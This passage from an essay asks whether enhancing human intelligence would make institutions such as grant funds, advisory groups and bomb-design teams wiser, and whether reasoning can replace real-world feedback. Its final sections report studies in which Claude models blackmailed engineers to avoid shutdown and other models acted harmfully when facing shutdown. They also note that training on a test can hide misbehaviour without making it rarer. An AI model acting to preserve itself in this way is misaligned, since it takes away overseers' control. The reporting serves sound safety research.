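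Bankman-Fried's own reasoning was more unusual. In an interview with Cowen earlier that year, he said, with some caveats, that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep playing. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so ten in a row raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything is left after ten is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. His arithmetic was right. Most people would refuse because they care about more than the average outcome, and a higher IQ would not necessarily have changed his mind.

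His incentives also encouraged him to gamble, because he kept the gains when a bet paid off, while customers who had never agreed to it bore much of the loss when it failed. Nobody at FTX had the power and information to stop him, since the company had no effective independent board and its accounts were a mess. He had in effect borrowed from people who could ask for their money back on any day, which made the business as fragile as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Better reasoning might have saved that fund, but more intelligence might just have helped Bankman-Fried hide the theft for longer.

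### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is now one of the main funders of enhancement research. It planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, about a tenth of it through Jaan Tallinn's $2–4 million round for self-enhancement. Charities and companies could apply for funding for technical research or for philosophical work on how people should use the technology.

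The fund asks several people, called recommenders, to evaluate the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. A recommender might think that the first dollar is very valuable and that money beyond $1 million would not help. The software then lets the recommenders take turns spending small amounts, each time on the applicant who would do the most good with the next dollar according to their own curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much of his money each one directs, and he can adjust the final grants.

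An applicant therefore needs one enthusiast rather than a majority, which helps unusual ideas. If each of six recommenders has a 20% chance of recognising an excellent but strange project, the chance that at least one does is 74%, while the chance that four or more do is under 2%.

The same rule also helps harmful projects get funded. If each of the six recommenders has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 26%. If smarter recommenders made this mistake only 2% of the time, the chance would fall to 11%. These numbers are invented, and real recommenders discuss applications and can talk each other out of mistakes. Requiring a majority would make such errors very rare, but it would also exclude nearly all the strange, excellent projects. In 2025 the fund also used an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves,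 but it directed only about a tenth of the money.

That round included $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, which is one of the missing steps towards large genetic gains. The six recommenders in the main track directed $559,000 of this, the artificial recommender directed the rest, and the six people in the two other tracks directed nothing. We can't be sure they disliked the project, because once one recommender has funded a project, the others have less reason to add another dollar.

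The method depends on careful recommenders, but they have been short of time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the fund's main 2026 round writes that the organisers asked for 30 hours of work but required much more. Thirty hours spread over 200 applications is nine minutes each. The recommender relied on AI summaries and thinks they read no application in full. One experienced colleague had drawn curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed them when challenged. The recommender still thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system would with the same budget.

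A member of the team behind the software replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the applications, and that they did divide up the work. Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part four times, is more positive about the fund in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, but agrees that the process was breaking down. He says nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications in their head. He also found many more good projects than the money could cover. In 2021 recommenders had struggled to find enough worthwhile projects, so they mostly judged whether each one was good enough. When money is short, they have to rank good projects against each other, which is what the NIH reviewers did badly.

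Smarter recommenders could read faster and remember more. But giving each person fewer applications would also help, and could start next year. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same basic method, lets evaluators stick to subjects they know. It pays them 2% of the money that donors let them direct. This should attract good people, but it rewards them for persuading donors rather than for being right. Paying them for results would be hard because there is so little evidence about which grants worked.

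The critic's most serious complaint may be that nobody at the Survival and Flourishing Fund is responsible for following applicants from year to year. Most recommenders are new to the job. Even the feedback that exists, such as whether a team did what it promised, may never reach the people making the next decision.

TsviBT, a recommender in the self-enhancement round, said he would have to rely on other people's expertise and would look for credentials, past success, clear analysis and endorsements. He also thought he was unlikely to back anyone he had not spoken to. These criteria are sensible, but Bankman-Fried would have done well on most of them in early 2022.

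The fund expected to announce the awards by the end of November 2026. They could well exceed $4 million, since every round from the second half of 2022 to 2025 exceeded the planned amount or range, according to the announcement for 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for earlier years. Some of the work, such as trying to grow a healthy human egg in a laboratory, could give funders clear results within a few years. TsviBT would also like someone to develop tests that detect a genuine rise in intelligence, which would help funders learn whether an enhancement had worked.

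## Do smarter members make a wiser institution?

Funders, ministries and AI companies make most of their important decisions in groups, and clever people can still quarrel, keep quiet or all make the same mistake. The evidence that intelligence helps is strongest for cooperation.

### Cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

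Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. You would earn an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points by always cooperating, but only 50 + (3 × 25) = 125 by always defecting.

The players, students at the University of Warwick, took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play many of these games in 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game. The researchers had put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling the players. When the researchers later asked roughly 100 players how the sessions had been formed, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

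Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the higher scorers' cooperation rate rose to 80–90%, while the lower scorers' stayed at about 40%. The higher scorers were no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The lower scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but lost them far more later. Proto and colleagues think these players tended to lose sight of the plan they were following. Such lapses were rare, but each one could end a profitable partnership and make the victim warier of the next partner.

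Agreeableness mattered less than intelligence. When the researchers sorted players by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the gap was small by the end. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because their members were more cautious about being exploited. These results are mildly discouraging for proposals to enhance people's motives rather than their intelligence.

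The advantage of intelligence mostly disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%. Both groups then rarely cooperated, except in one session of higher scorers. The payoffs help to explain why. A player who starts by cooperating loses 13 points if the partner always defects. With a 75% chance of another round, the player gains 67 points if the partner reciprocates, so the risk is worth taking if at least 16% of partners would do so. With a 50% chance, the gain is only 21 points, so at least 38% of partners must be willing to reciprocate.

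Intelligence also made little difference in games where nobody could profit by breaking an agreement. In one, the stag hunt, two players earn 48 points each if both hunt a stag. Either can earn a guaranteed 25 by hunting a hare, but a player who hunts the stag alone earns nothing. Both groups soon settled on the stag.

So intelligence helped people resist a small immediate gain for a larger future one. Many arms-control agreements pose this kind of problem, since governments deal with each other for decades and can punish cheating. A race to build AGI may not, because a company that expects the first AGI to decide everything may see no later round in which anyone could punish it. A more intelligent chief executive might notice this sooner. A treaty with frequent inspections would help by catching cheats before the race was over.

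### Mixing people of different ability

Most institutions would have both enhanced and unenhanced members. When Proto and colleagues did not sort players by score, cooperation did not differ significantly from that in the higher scorers' sessions, and it was about 14 percentage points higher than in the lower scorers' sessions. The higher scorers seem to have taught the others to cooperate by consistently punishing defection. They earned more at first, but the gap had closed by the end, so they do not seem to have exploited anyone.

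This supports the case for enhancement, because it suggests that the benefits would spread to people who were not enhanced. It also suggests that if enhanced people left to form their own organisations, those who remained would cooperate less well.

However, these players did not know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players were less willing to trust less able partners. In another game, where players had to agree on whose favourite outcome to choose, the more intelligent sometimes tried to force their own. Enhancement might be hard to keep secret, especially if it added 50 IQ points, so enhanced and unenhanced colleagues might cooperate less well than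 the students in the mixed sessions did.

An older analysis also links intelligence to cooperation. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. A hundred points is roughly half a standard deviation among test-takers.

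This is weaker evidence than the Warwick experiment. Universities with high scores also tend to have richer students, who may feel more loyalty to each other, and the experiments differed in their rules and payoffs. All the players were students, so the results may not apply to people with less education. But Segal and Hershberger (1999) found a similar pattern when twins played 100 rounds against each other. Pairs with higher average IQs cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.31.

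Even the Warwick researchers grouped people by their existing intelligence. Nobody has raised some players' intelligence and checked whether they cooperate more. Greater cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it, as when members of Aum Shinrikyo worked together to make nerve gas.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Institutions also have to solve problems. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally better at this than others. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in the groups' results, about as much as general intelligence typically explains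 among individuals.

Surprisingly, this factor had little to do with how intelligent the members were. In the larger of the two studies, with 152 groups, its correlation with members' average intelligence was only 0.15, so average intelligence accounted for about 2% of the variation between groups. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if they shared the talking more equally, and if they included more women. A follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that the eye test predicted performance equally well in groups that worked online.

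Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in intelligence between groups. They found no evidence that having more women or taking turns made groups more intelligent.

Bates and Gupta relied more than the other team on tasks that resemble ordinary IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters, so we would expect IQ to matter more in their studies. Both teams also had few groups. According to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), it takes about 84 groups to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably, and about 782 to detect one of 0.1. Bates and Gupta's studies had 26, 40 and 40.

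Rowe and colleagues also noticed that the results depended on who did the research. Woolley and her collaborators found the collective factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. The average correlation between the factor and members' IQ was 0.10 in her group's studies and 0.32 in the independent ones. The teams chose different tasks, so the difference need not mean that anyone was biased, but it is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

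*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a collective intelligence factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Woolley and a co-author from the 2010 paper were on this team, so the analysis does not settle the dispute between her group and its critics. Able members may also find it easier to work well together, so some good teamwork may itself result from their ability.

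The largest body of evidence suggests that intelligence has a moderate effect. In three reviews covering workplaces as well as laboratories, the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance was 0.28. *High-performing teams*, a later study of 85 students, cites a similar figure of 0.31 and finds no significant benefit from taking turns, reading emotions or having more women. But when Rowe and colleagues pooled five samples from research on the collective factor, the correlation between members' intelligence and performance on a separate task was only 0.06.

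Even a weak correlation could mean a useful gain from enhancement. Randomly formed groups differ much less in average IQ than individuals do, because clever and less clever members balance out. With three members, the standard deviation of the group's average is 15/√3, or about 8.7 points. If every member gained 15 points, the average would rise by 1.7 standard deviations. At Woolley's correlation of 0.15, the group's performance would improve by about 0.26 standard deviations, moving a typical group to about the 60th percentile. At 0.28, it would reach about the 69th. If everyone gained 50 points, the group would reach about the 81st percentile at the lower correlation and the 95th at the higher one, though nobody knows whether the relationship continues that far.

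These calculations assume that higher intelligence causes the better performance. Most of the laboratory groups also worked together for no more than an hour or two, and none had to warn a government minister that a project he supported would fail.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Within three days Castro's forces had killed more than 100 of them and captured nearly all the rest. President Kennedy had approved the plan after discussing it with highly accomplished advisers, including McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean, and the Harvard historian Arthur Schlesinger.

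The psychologist Irving Janis used this decision as a leading example in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Groupthink is the suppression of doubt and dissent in a close group that values agreement. Kennedy's advisers accepted that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains and fight as guerrillas. Anyone could have seen on a map that the mountains were about 80 miles away, across swamp and jungle.

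Schlesinger put his serious doubts in a memo to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert privately told him to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind. Janis thought each adviser took the others' silence for agreement, so the group seemed more confident than its members were.

The example suggests why adding intelligence might help less than expected. Suppose each of ten advisers has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a plan, and anyone who spots it has a 10% chance of speaking up. The chance that someone spots the flaw is 97%, but the chance that anyone mentions it is only 26%. If enhancement doubled each adviser's chance of spotting the flaw to 60%, the chance that someone mentioned it would rise to 46%. If the president instead made advisers comfortable enough that anyone who spotted the flaw had a 50% chance of speaking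 up, it would rise to 80% without any enhancement.

Kennedy seems to have learned from the failure. During the Cuban missile crisis 18 months later, he stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would speak more freely. They divided into smaller groups to work out competing plans, and Robert Kennedy and another adviser attacked weak arguments. Many of the advisers were the same people, presumably with the same IQs. The crisis ended without a war, though this also owed a lot to luck and to the decisions of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

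### Does groupthink exist?

Janis chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, and suppressed doubts are easy to find in the history of a disaster. Successful groups may suppress doubts just as often. Roderick Kramer (1998) used records released after Janis wrote to argue that politics explains the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink does. Kennedy had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower and feared looking weak if he cancelled it. If that is right, some of his advisers' silence was a sensible response to a president who had already decided.

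Tests have supported some parts of the theory better than others. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historians' accounts of the decisions that Janis had discussed. They broadly agreed with him about which groups had shown groupthink, but found no sign that close-knit groups were more prone to it. Poor procedures were a better predictor. In an experiment by Matie Flowers (1977), teams whose leaders announced their own view first and discouraged disagreement proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts than teams whose leaders encouraged discussion. Whether the members already knew each other made no difference. A review by James Esser (1998) also found little support for Janis's claim about close-knit groups and more for his claim about domineering leaders.

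There is stronger evidence that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows, which is a simpler problem. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) gave members of a group different facts about several candidates for a job. The best candidate was obvious to anyone who put all the facts together, but the groups usually chose someone else. A later review of such experiments found that groups were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the crucial facts were scattered among the members than when everyone had them all. More intelligent members might remember more and ask better questions, but they still can't use facts that nobody mentions.

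### When everyone makes the same mistake

Groups can be much more accurate than their members if the members make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic calculation in 1785. Suppose 11 judges must answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11

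which comes to about 92%. C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. But if all 11 rely on the same misleading report or make the same false assumption, they will be right or wrong together. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, and the other ten judges add nothing.

Real groups are somewhere in between. In the table, the judges all give the same answer to some share of the questions and answer the rest independently.

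| Questions on which all 11 think alike | Each judge right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| A quarter | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| Half | 81% | 89% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 80% | 90% |

By majority vote, 11 judges who think independently and are each right 70% of the time are more accurate than 11 judges who are each right 80% of the time but think alike on half the questions. Enhancement that raised each judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% would make the group less accurate if the judges also went from complete independence to thinking alike on more than about 35% of questions.

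The same formula can also support the case for enhancement. On a difficult question that misleads most people, each judge might have only a 40% chance of being right. A majority of 11 independent judges would then be right just 25% of the time, so consulting more people would make a correct answer less likely. If enhancement raised each judge's chance to 60%, the majority would be right 75% of the time. Some questions about existential risk may be like this, and on such questions a modest improvement in each member can make the group much more accurate.

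Pooling answers works well on intelligence tests. In a study described by Rowe and colleagues, people solved visual puzzles alone, and the researchers then counted the most common answer in each random group as the group's answer. The individuals' average IQ was 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. The 23-point gain required no discussion or genetic treatment. But each puzzle had one right answer and seven wrong ones, so people who were wrong often disagreed with each other. When people are wrong about a new technology, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

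### Would enhanced people err together?

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT worries that the first large group of enhanced people could form a close community with "more correlated failures". They might express the same views and correct each other's mistakes less often. They could also crowd into AI research instead of spreading across many fields. Other people might trust them too much, and they might be persuasive enough to get permission for research that society ought to forbid.

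Enhanced people might think alike for several reasons. TsviBT suggests that the first parents to use the technology may tend to be optimistic about technology, hostile to regulation and inclined to enlist their children in their causes. The children might then go to the same schools and meet at the same events. If a few companies supplied most of the genetic scores, the children would also share many selected variants. If some of those variants also made people less cautious, a generation of enhanced researchers might underestimate the same danger.

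The answer depends partly on how many enhanced members sit on the same committee and whether they judge independently. Suppose a board has eight ordinary members, who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, and three enhanced members, who are each right 85% of the time. If the enhanced members also judge independently, the majority is right about 96% of the time. If they always agree with each other, the figure falls to 92%, the same as for 11 ordinary members. With five enhanced members who always agree and six ordinary ones, it falls to 87%, because the enhanced members need only one more vote to win. The board would do even worse if the ordinary members deferred to the enhanced ones.

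But the people who now decide about dangerous technology are also far from independent of one another. Many leaders of AI companies went to similar universities, live near each other and read the same things. Enhanced people would make things worse only if they were even more alike. Wider access to enhancement would also bring in families with different beliefs, and children often reject their parents' causes. Intelligence may itself make people's mistakes less alike, if it helps them reason for themselves instead of copying an expert.

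Nobody can yet measure whether strongly enhanced people would make similar errors, because there are no such people. Once there are some, researchers could ask them to forecast events separately and check whether their errors were more alike than those of equally accurate ordinary forecasters. High accuracy alone would not be reassuring. The superforecasters had excellent records, but as a group they expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

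### Could smarter people design better institutions?

Designing institutions is also a hard intellectual problem, and greater intelligence might help solve it. People had to invent the secret ballot, the randomised trial and the independent audit, each of which makes it harder for one person's power or prejudice to decide the result. Smarter people might invent a treaty that makes secret AI projects detectable without exposing trade secrets, or a way for experts to pool their judgements without copying each other. One such invention could improve the decisions of millions of unenhanced people.

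This is probably the best argument that intelligence could make institutions wiser. It fits TsviBT's general view that if society misuses cleverness, more cleverness might help solve that problem. It also does not require enhanced people to run anything, since others could test their proposals and adopt the ones that worked.

Many useful designs already exist, however, and institutions often don't use them. FTX, for example, had no independent board, although such boards were a familiar safeguard. A committee can ask its members to write down their estimates before anyone speaks, which takes little time and keeps the first speaker from influencing the rest. A leader can assign someone to argue against a plan, or give their own opinion last. Leaders who want approval more than advice have little reason to do any of this.

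Clever members can also find ways around the rules, or write them for their own benefit. The more intelligent players who tried to force their favourite outcome in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment might also have tried to force it when drafting a constitution. A rule that works now may fail if some of the people it governs are much cleverer than the people enforcing it.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT compares caring about society's long-term future to a stag hunt, because being honest and patient is worthwhile only if enough other people are too. Fraud and injustice destroy people's confidence that others will be. The Warwick students solved their stag hunt easily whatever their test scores, but they could all see the payoffs and soon learned that their partners would cooperate. A smarter official might have a better idea for rebuilding trust after a scandal, but people would still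 need to see the institution keep its promises for some time before they trusted it.

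## Can better reasoning replace feedback from the real world?

Kennedy's advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis better partly because they had already failed at the Bay of Pigs, but people can learn from a failure this way only if they survive it.

TsviBT argues that creating AGI allows just one attempt, because the first failure would kill everyone. He thinks some political problems allow almost as little trial and error. For instance, nobody can run a hundred different US governments for a century each to see which works best. People have to understand such problems in advance instead of relying on experiments, and he thinks greater intelligence is especially valuable for that.

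Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone alive can reason well enough to solve alignment without feedback from the real world. According to If Anyone Builds It, people aren't yet intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Scientists grow fond of their theories and give them up only when experiments force them to, and sometimes not even then. But people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident, and a plan they expected to work would work.

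The opposing view is that sound judgement comes mainly from testing ideas and seeing the results. Intelligent people may learn more from each result, but without any results they can't tell a good theory from an equally elegant bad one. If this is right, enhanced researchers could be more persuasive than today's researchers but as wrong about alignment.

### When experts can trust their intuition

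Much of the support for the opposing view comes from research on experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes how Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. This generally worked well. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure of them.

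They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains reliable clues about what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses caring for newborns could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't have such clues to learn, however long they practise.

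The education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes a related distinction, made by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and reliable. Weather forecasters work in one, since they soon see whether it rained. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading. One of Hogarth's examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself while each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

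Kahneman and Klein also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. Experts may also not notice the limits of their skill. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters and engineers seem to be better than most experts at recognising the limits of their knowledge, which Kahneman and Klein connect with the clear feedback they get. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope that enhanced people would know when they were wrong without anyone showing them, because that ability may itself come largely from feedback.

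The evidence is limited because Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick intuitive judgements, not years of careful reasoning. They also say that talent matters, and one of their examples supports the case for enhancement. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got this wrong, compared with 90% at some less selective ones. So able people more often catch a tempting mistake by themselves, but many of the strongest students still missed one they could have caught in a few seconds.

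### Einstein and the alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the alchemists' false confidence with Einstein's success. He finished general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915, decades before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

Einstein's theory of general relativity was an extraordinary achievement, but how he reached it is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without feedback. He worked on it for eight years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version with the wrong equations, after Einstein had considered and rejected something close to the right ones. In March 1914 he told a friend that he no longer doubted the theory, whatever astronomers found during the coming eclipse. They planned to measure how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, and his theory then predicted only half the true amount. The First World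 War broke out before the eclipse, and Russia interned the German astronomer who had gone to Crimea to observe it.

Einstein found the mistake himself, so he didn't need the eclipse, but he did have other evidence. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century (about an eightieth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. The 1913 equations accounted for only 18 of those arcseconds, and the 1915 equations for all 43. He also relied on very precise experiments showing that gravity makes all objects fall at the same rate. He needed far fewer results than other physicists, but the ones he had were accurate, and he could check his theory against them with a calculation.

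The alchemists had worse feedback. Assayers could tell them whether they had made gold, but not why they had failed. An alchemist could always blame impure ingredients or the wrong heat and try again. No chemical process can turn one element into another, so none of their attempts could have worked.

Isaac Newton, who was no less intelligent than Einstein, wrote about a million words on alchemy and spent decades on recipes that led nowhere. When he explained the orbits of the planets, he could check his ideas against accurate measurements, but in alchemy he had little to check them against except other people's obscure books. Einstein spent most of his last 30 years looking for a theory to unite gravity and electromagnetism, with very little experimental guidance, and never found one.

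These are only two people, and someone even more intelligent might do better. But Newton would probably have given up alchemy sooner if very high intelligence were enough for people to recognize when they were wrong.

### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a problem they had only one chance to get right. Some of them worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. They concluded from calculations that it wouldn't, and tested the bomb in July 1945.

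Three of them set out the argument in a 1946 report, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary. A fire keeps spreading only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, fast-moving electrons radiate energy away, and the air is too transparent to trap it. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that nuclei reacted practically every time they touched. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

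We can't infer much from the atmosphere's survival, because if it had burned, nobody would be here to discuss the calculation. But later physics supports their answer. In 1979 two American physicists calculated that even the oceans, which contain better fuel than the air, would burn only if they had 20 times as much heavy hydrogen and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 went much worse. American scientists expected this hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 6 or 7 megatons of TNT, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. It released 15 megatons. About 40% of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would contribute to the explosion. They expected little from the rest, which was lithium-7. But neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into helium and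 tritium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains, and tritium is an excellent fusion fuel. Fallout exposed about 665 Marshall Islanders to excessive radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died.

The scientists reasoned better than this suggests, according to the official history. *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that 11 days before the test, the designers gave an upper limit of 15 megatons. They did not expect a yield that large but thought safety planners should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the expected yield, because the planners had not properly considered material falling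 from the stratosphere.

The scientists did much better when they needed only an upper limit. To rule out a burning atmosphere, they just had to show that energy losses would exceed gains, so they could exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. Predicting Bravo's yield required getting a complicated process right, and they misjudged one of its reactions.

A cautious calculation can still leave something out. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the chance of a disaster depends partly on the chance that the argument for safety is flawed:

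P(disaster) = P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed) + P(sound) × P(disaster if sound)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The real risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. If more intelligent scientists cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the risk would fall to about one in a million without anyone running an experiment. This is a strong reason to want better thinkers for problems that allow only one attempt. Better reasoning helps most when there is a well-tested theory to reason from, as there was for the bomb scientists. Nobody has a theory of AI that would let them show that a superintelligent system is safe even under pessimistic assumptions.

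### What a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes know that an argument is sound without testing it on the world. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

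This is a great success for reasoning, but it relied on feedback. Lean is about as kind a learning environment as there is, because an AI can submit a step, find out at once whether it is valid, and try again as often as necessary.

Alignment has no such check, partly because nobody can state the goal precisely enough. The Riemann hypothesis can be written in one line of mathematics, but nobody knows how to write "this AI will not harm people" in a form that a computer could verify for a system acting in the world.

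A proof also establishes only what follows from its assumptions. Suppose Bravo's designers had written their calculation in Lean, including the assumption that lithium-7 would contribute little. Lean could have verified every line, and the bomb would still have released 15 megatons. Proofs may help with parts of AI safety, such as showing that security software meets its specification. But someone would still have to find out whether the specification covered everything an AI might do.

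### How much feedback safety research gets

Many alignment researchers deny that they have only one attempt. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve safeguards step by step as their models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive, gain ability fairly slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to learn.

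*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of learning from failure. In fictional tests, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers who planned to shut them down. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choices, the rate fell to about 3%.

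But training on cases like the test didn't improve results on separate audits. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. With one twenty-eighth as much text, this worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples on the original test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

The researchers discovered this because they had kept some tests out of the training. If they had looked only at the blackmail test, they might have believed that the first method had made the model safe. They warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. The typhoid doctor had a similar problem, since his way of checking produced the result he expected. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business urges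 his colleagues to build kind systems. For AI safety, that partly means keeping some tests that developers never train on. Making the learning environment kinder could help researchers of any ability, and wouldn't take decades.

Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The problem remained in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

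Good test results can mislead, because AI models that give the same answers on a test may differ on other questions. Chloe Li and her colleagues trained two identical models to have exactly the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, so no test about cheese would have told them apart. Before that, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the first model then leaned towards pro-American policies, while the second favoured affordable art and fashion.

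Li's team also used the method to reduce harmful behaviour in tests where an AI faced being shut down. The rate fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. But they studied only one kind of misbehaviour, and didn't check whether the improvement would last through heavier training of other kinds.

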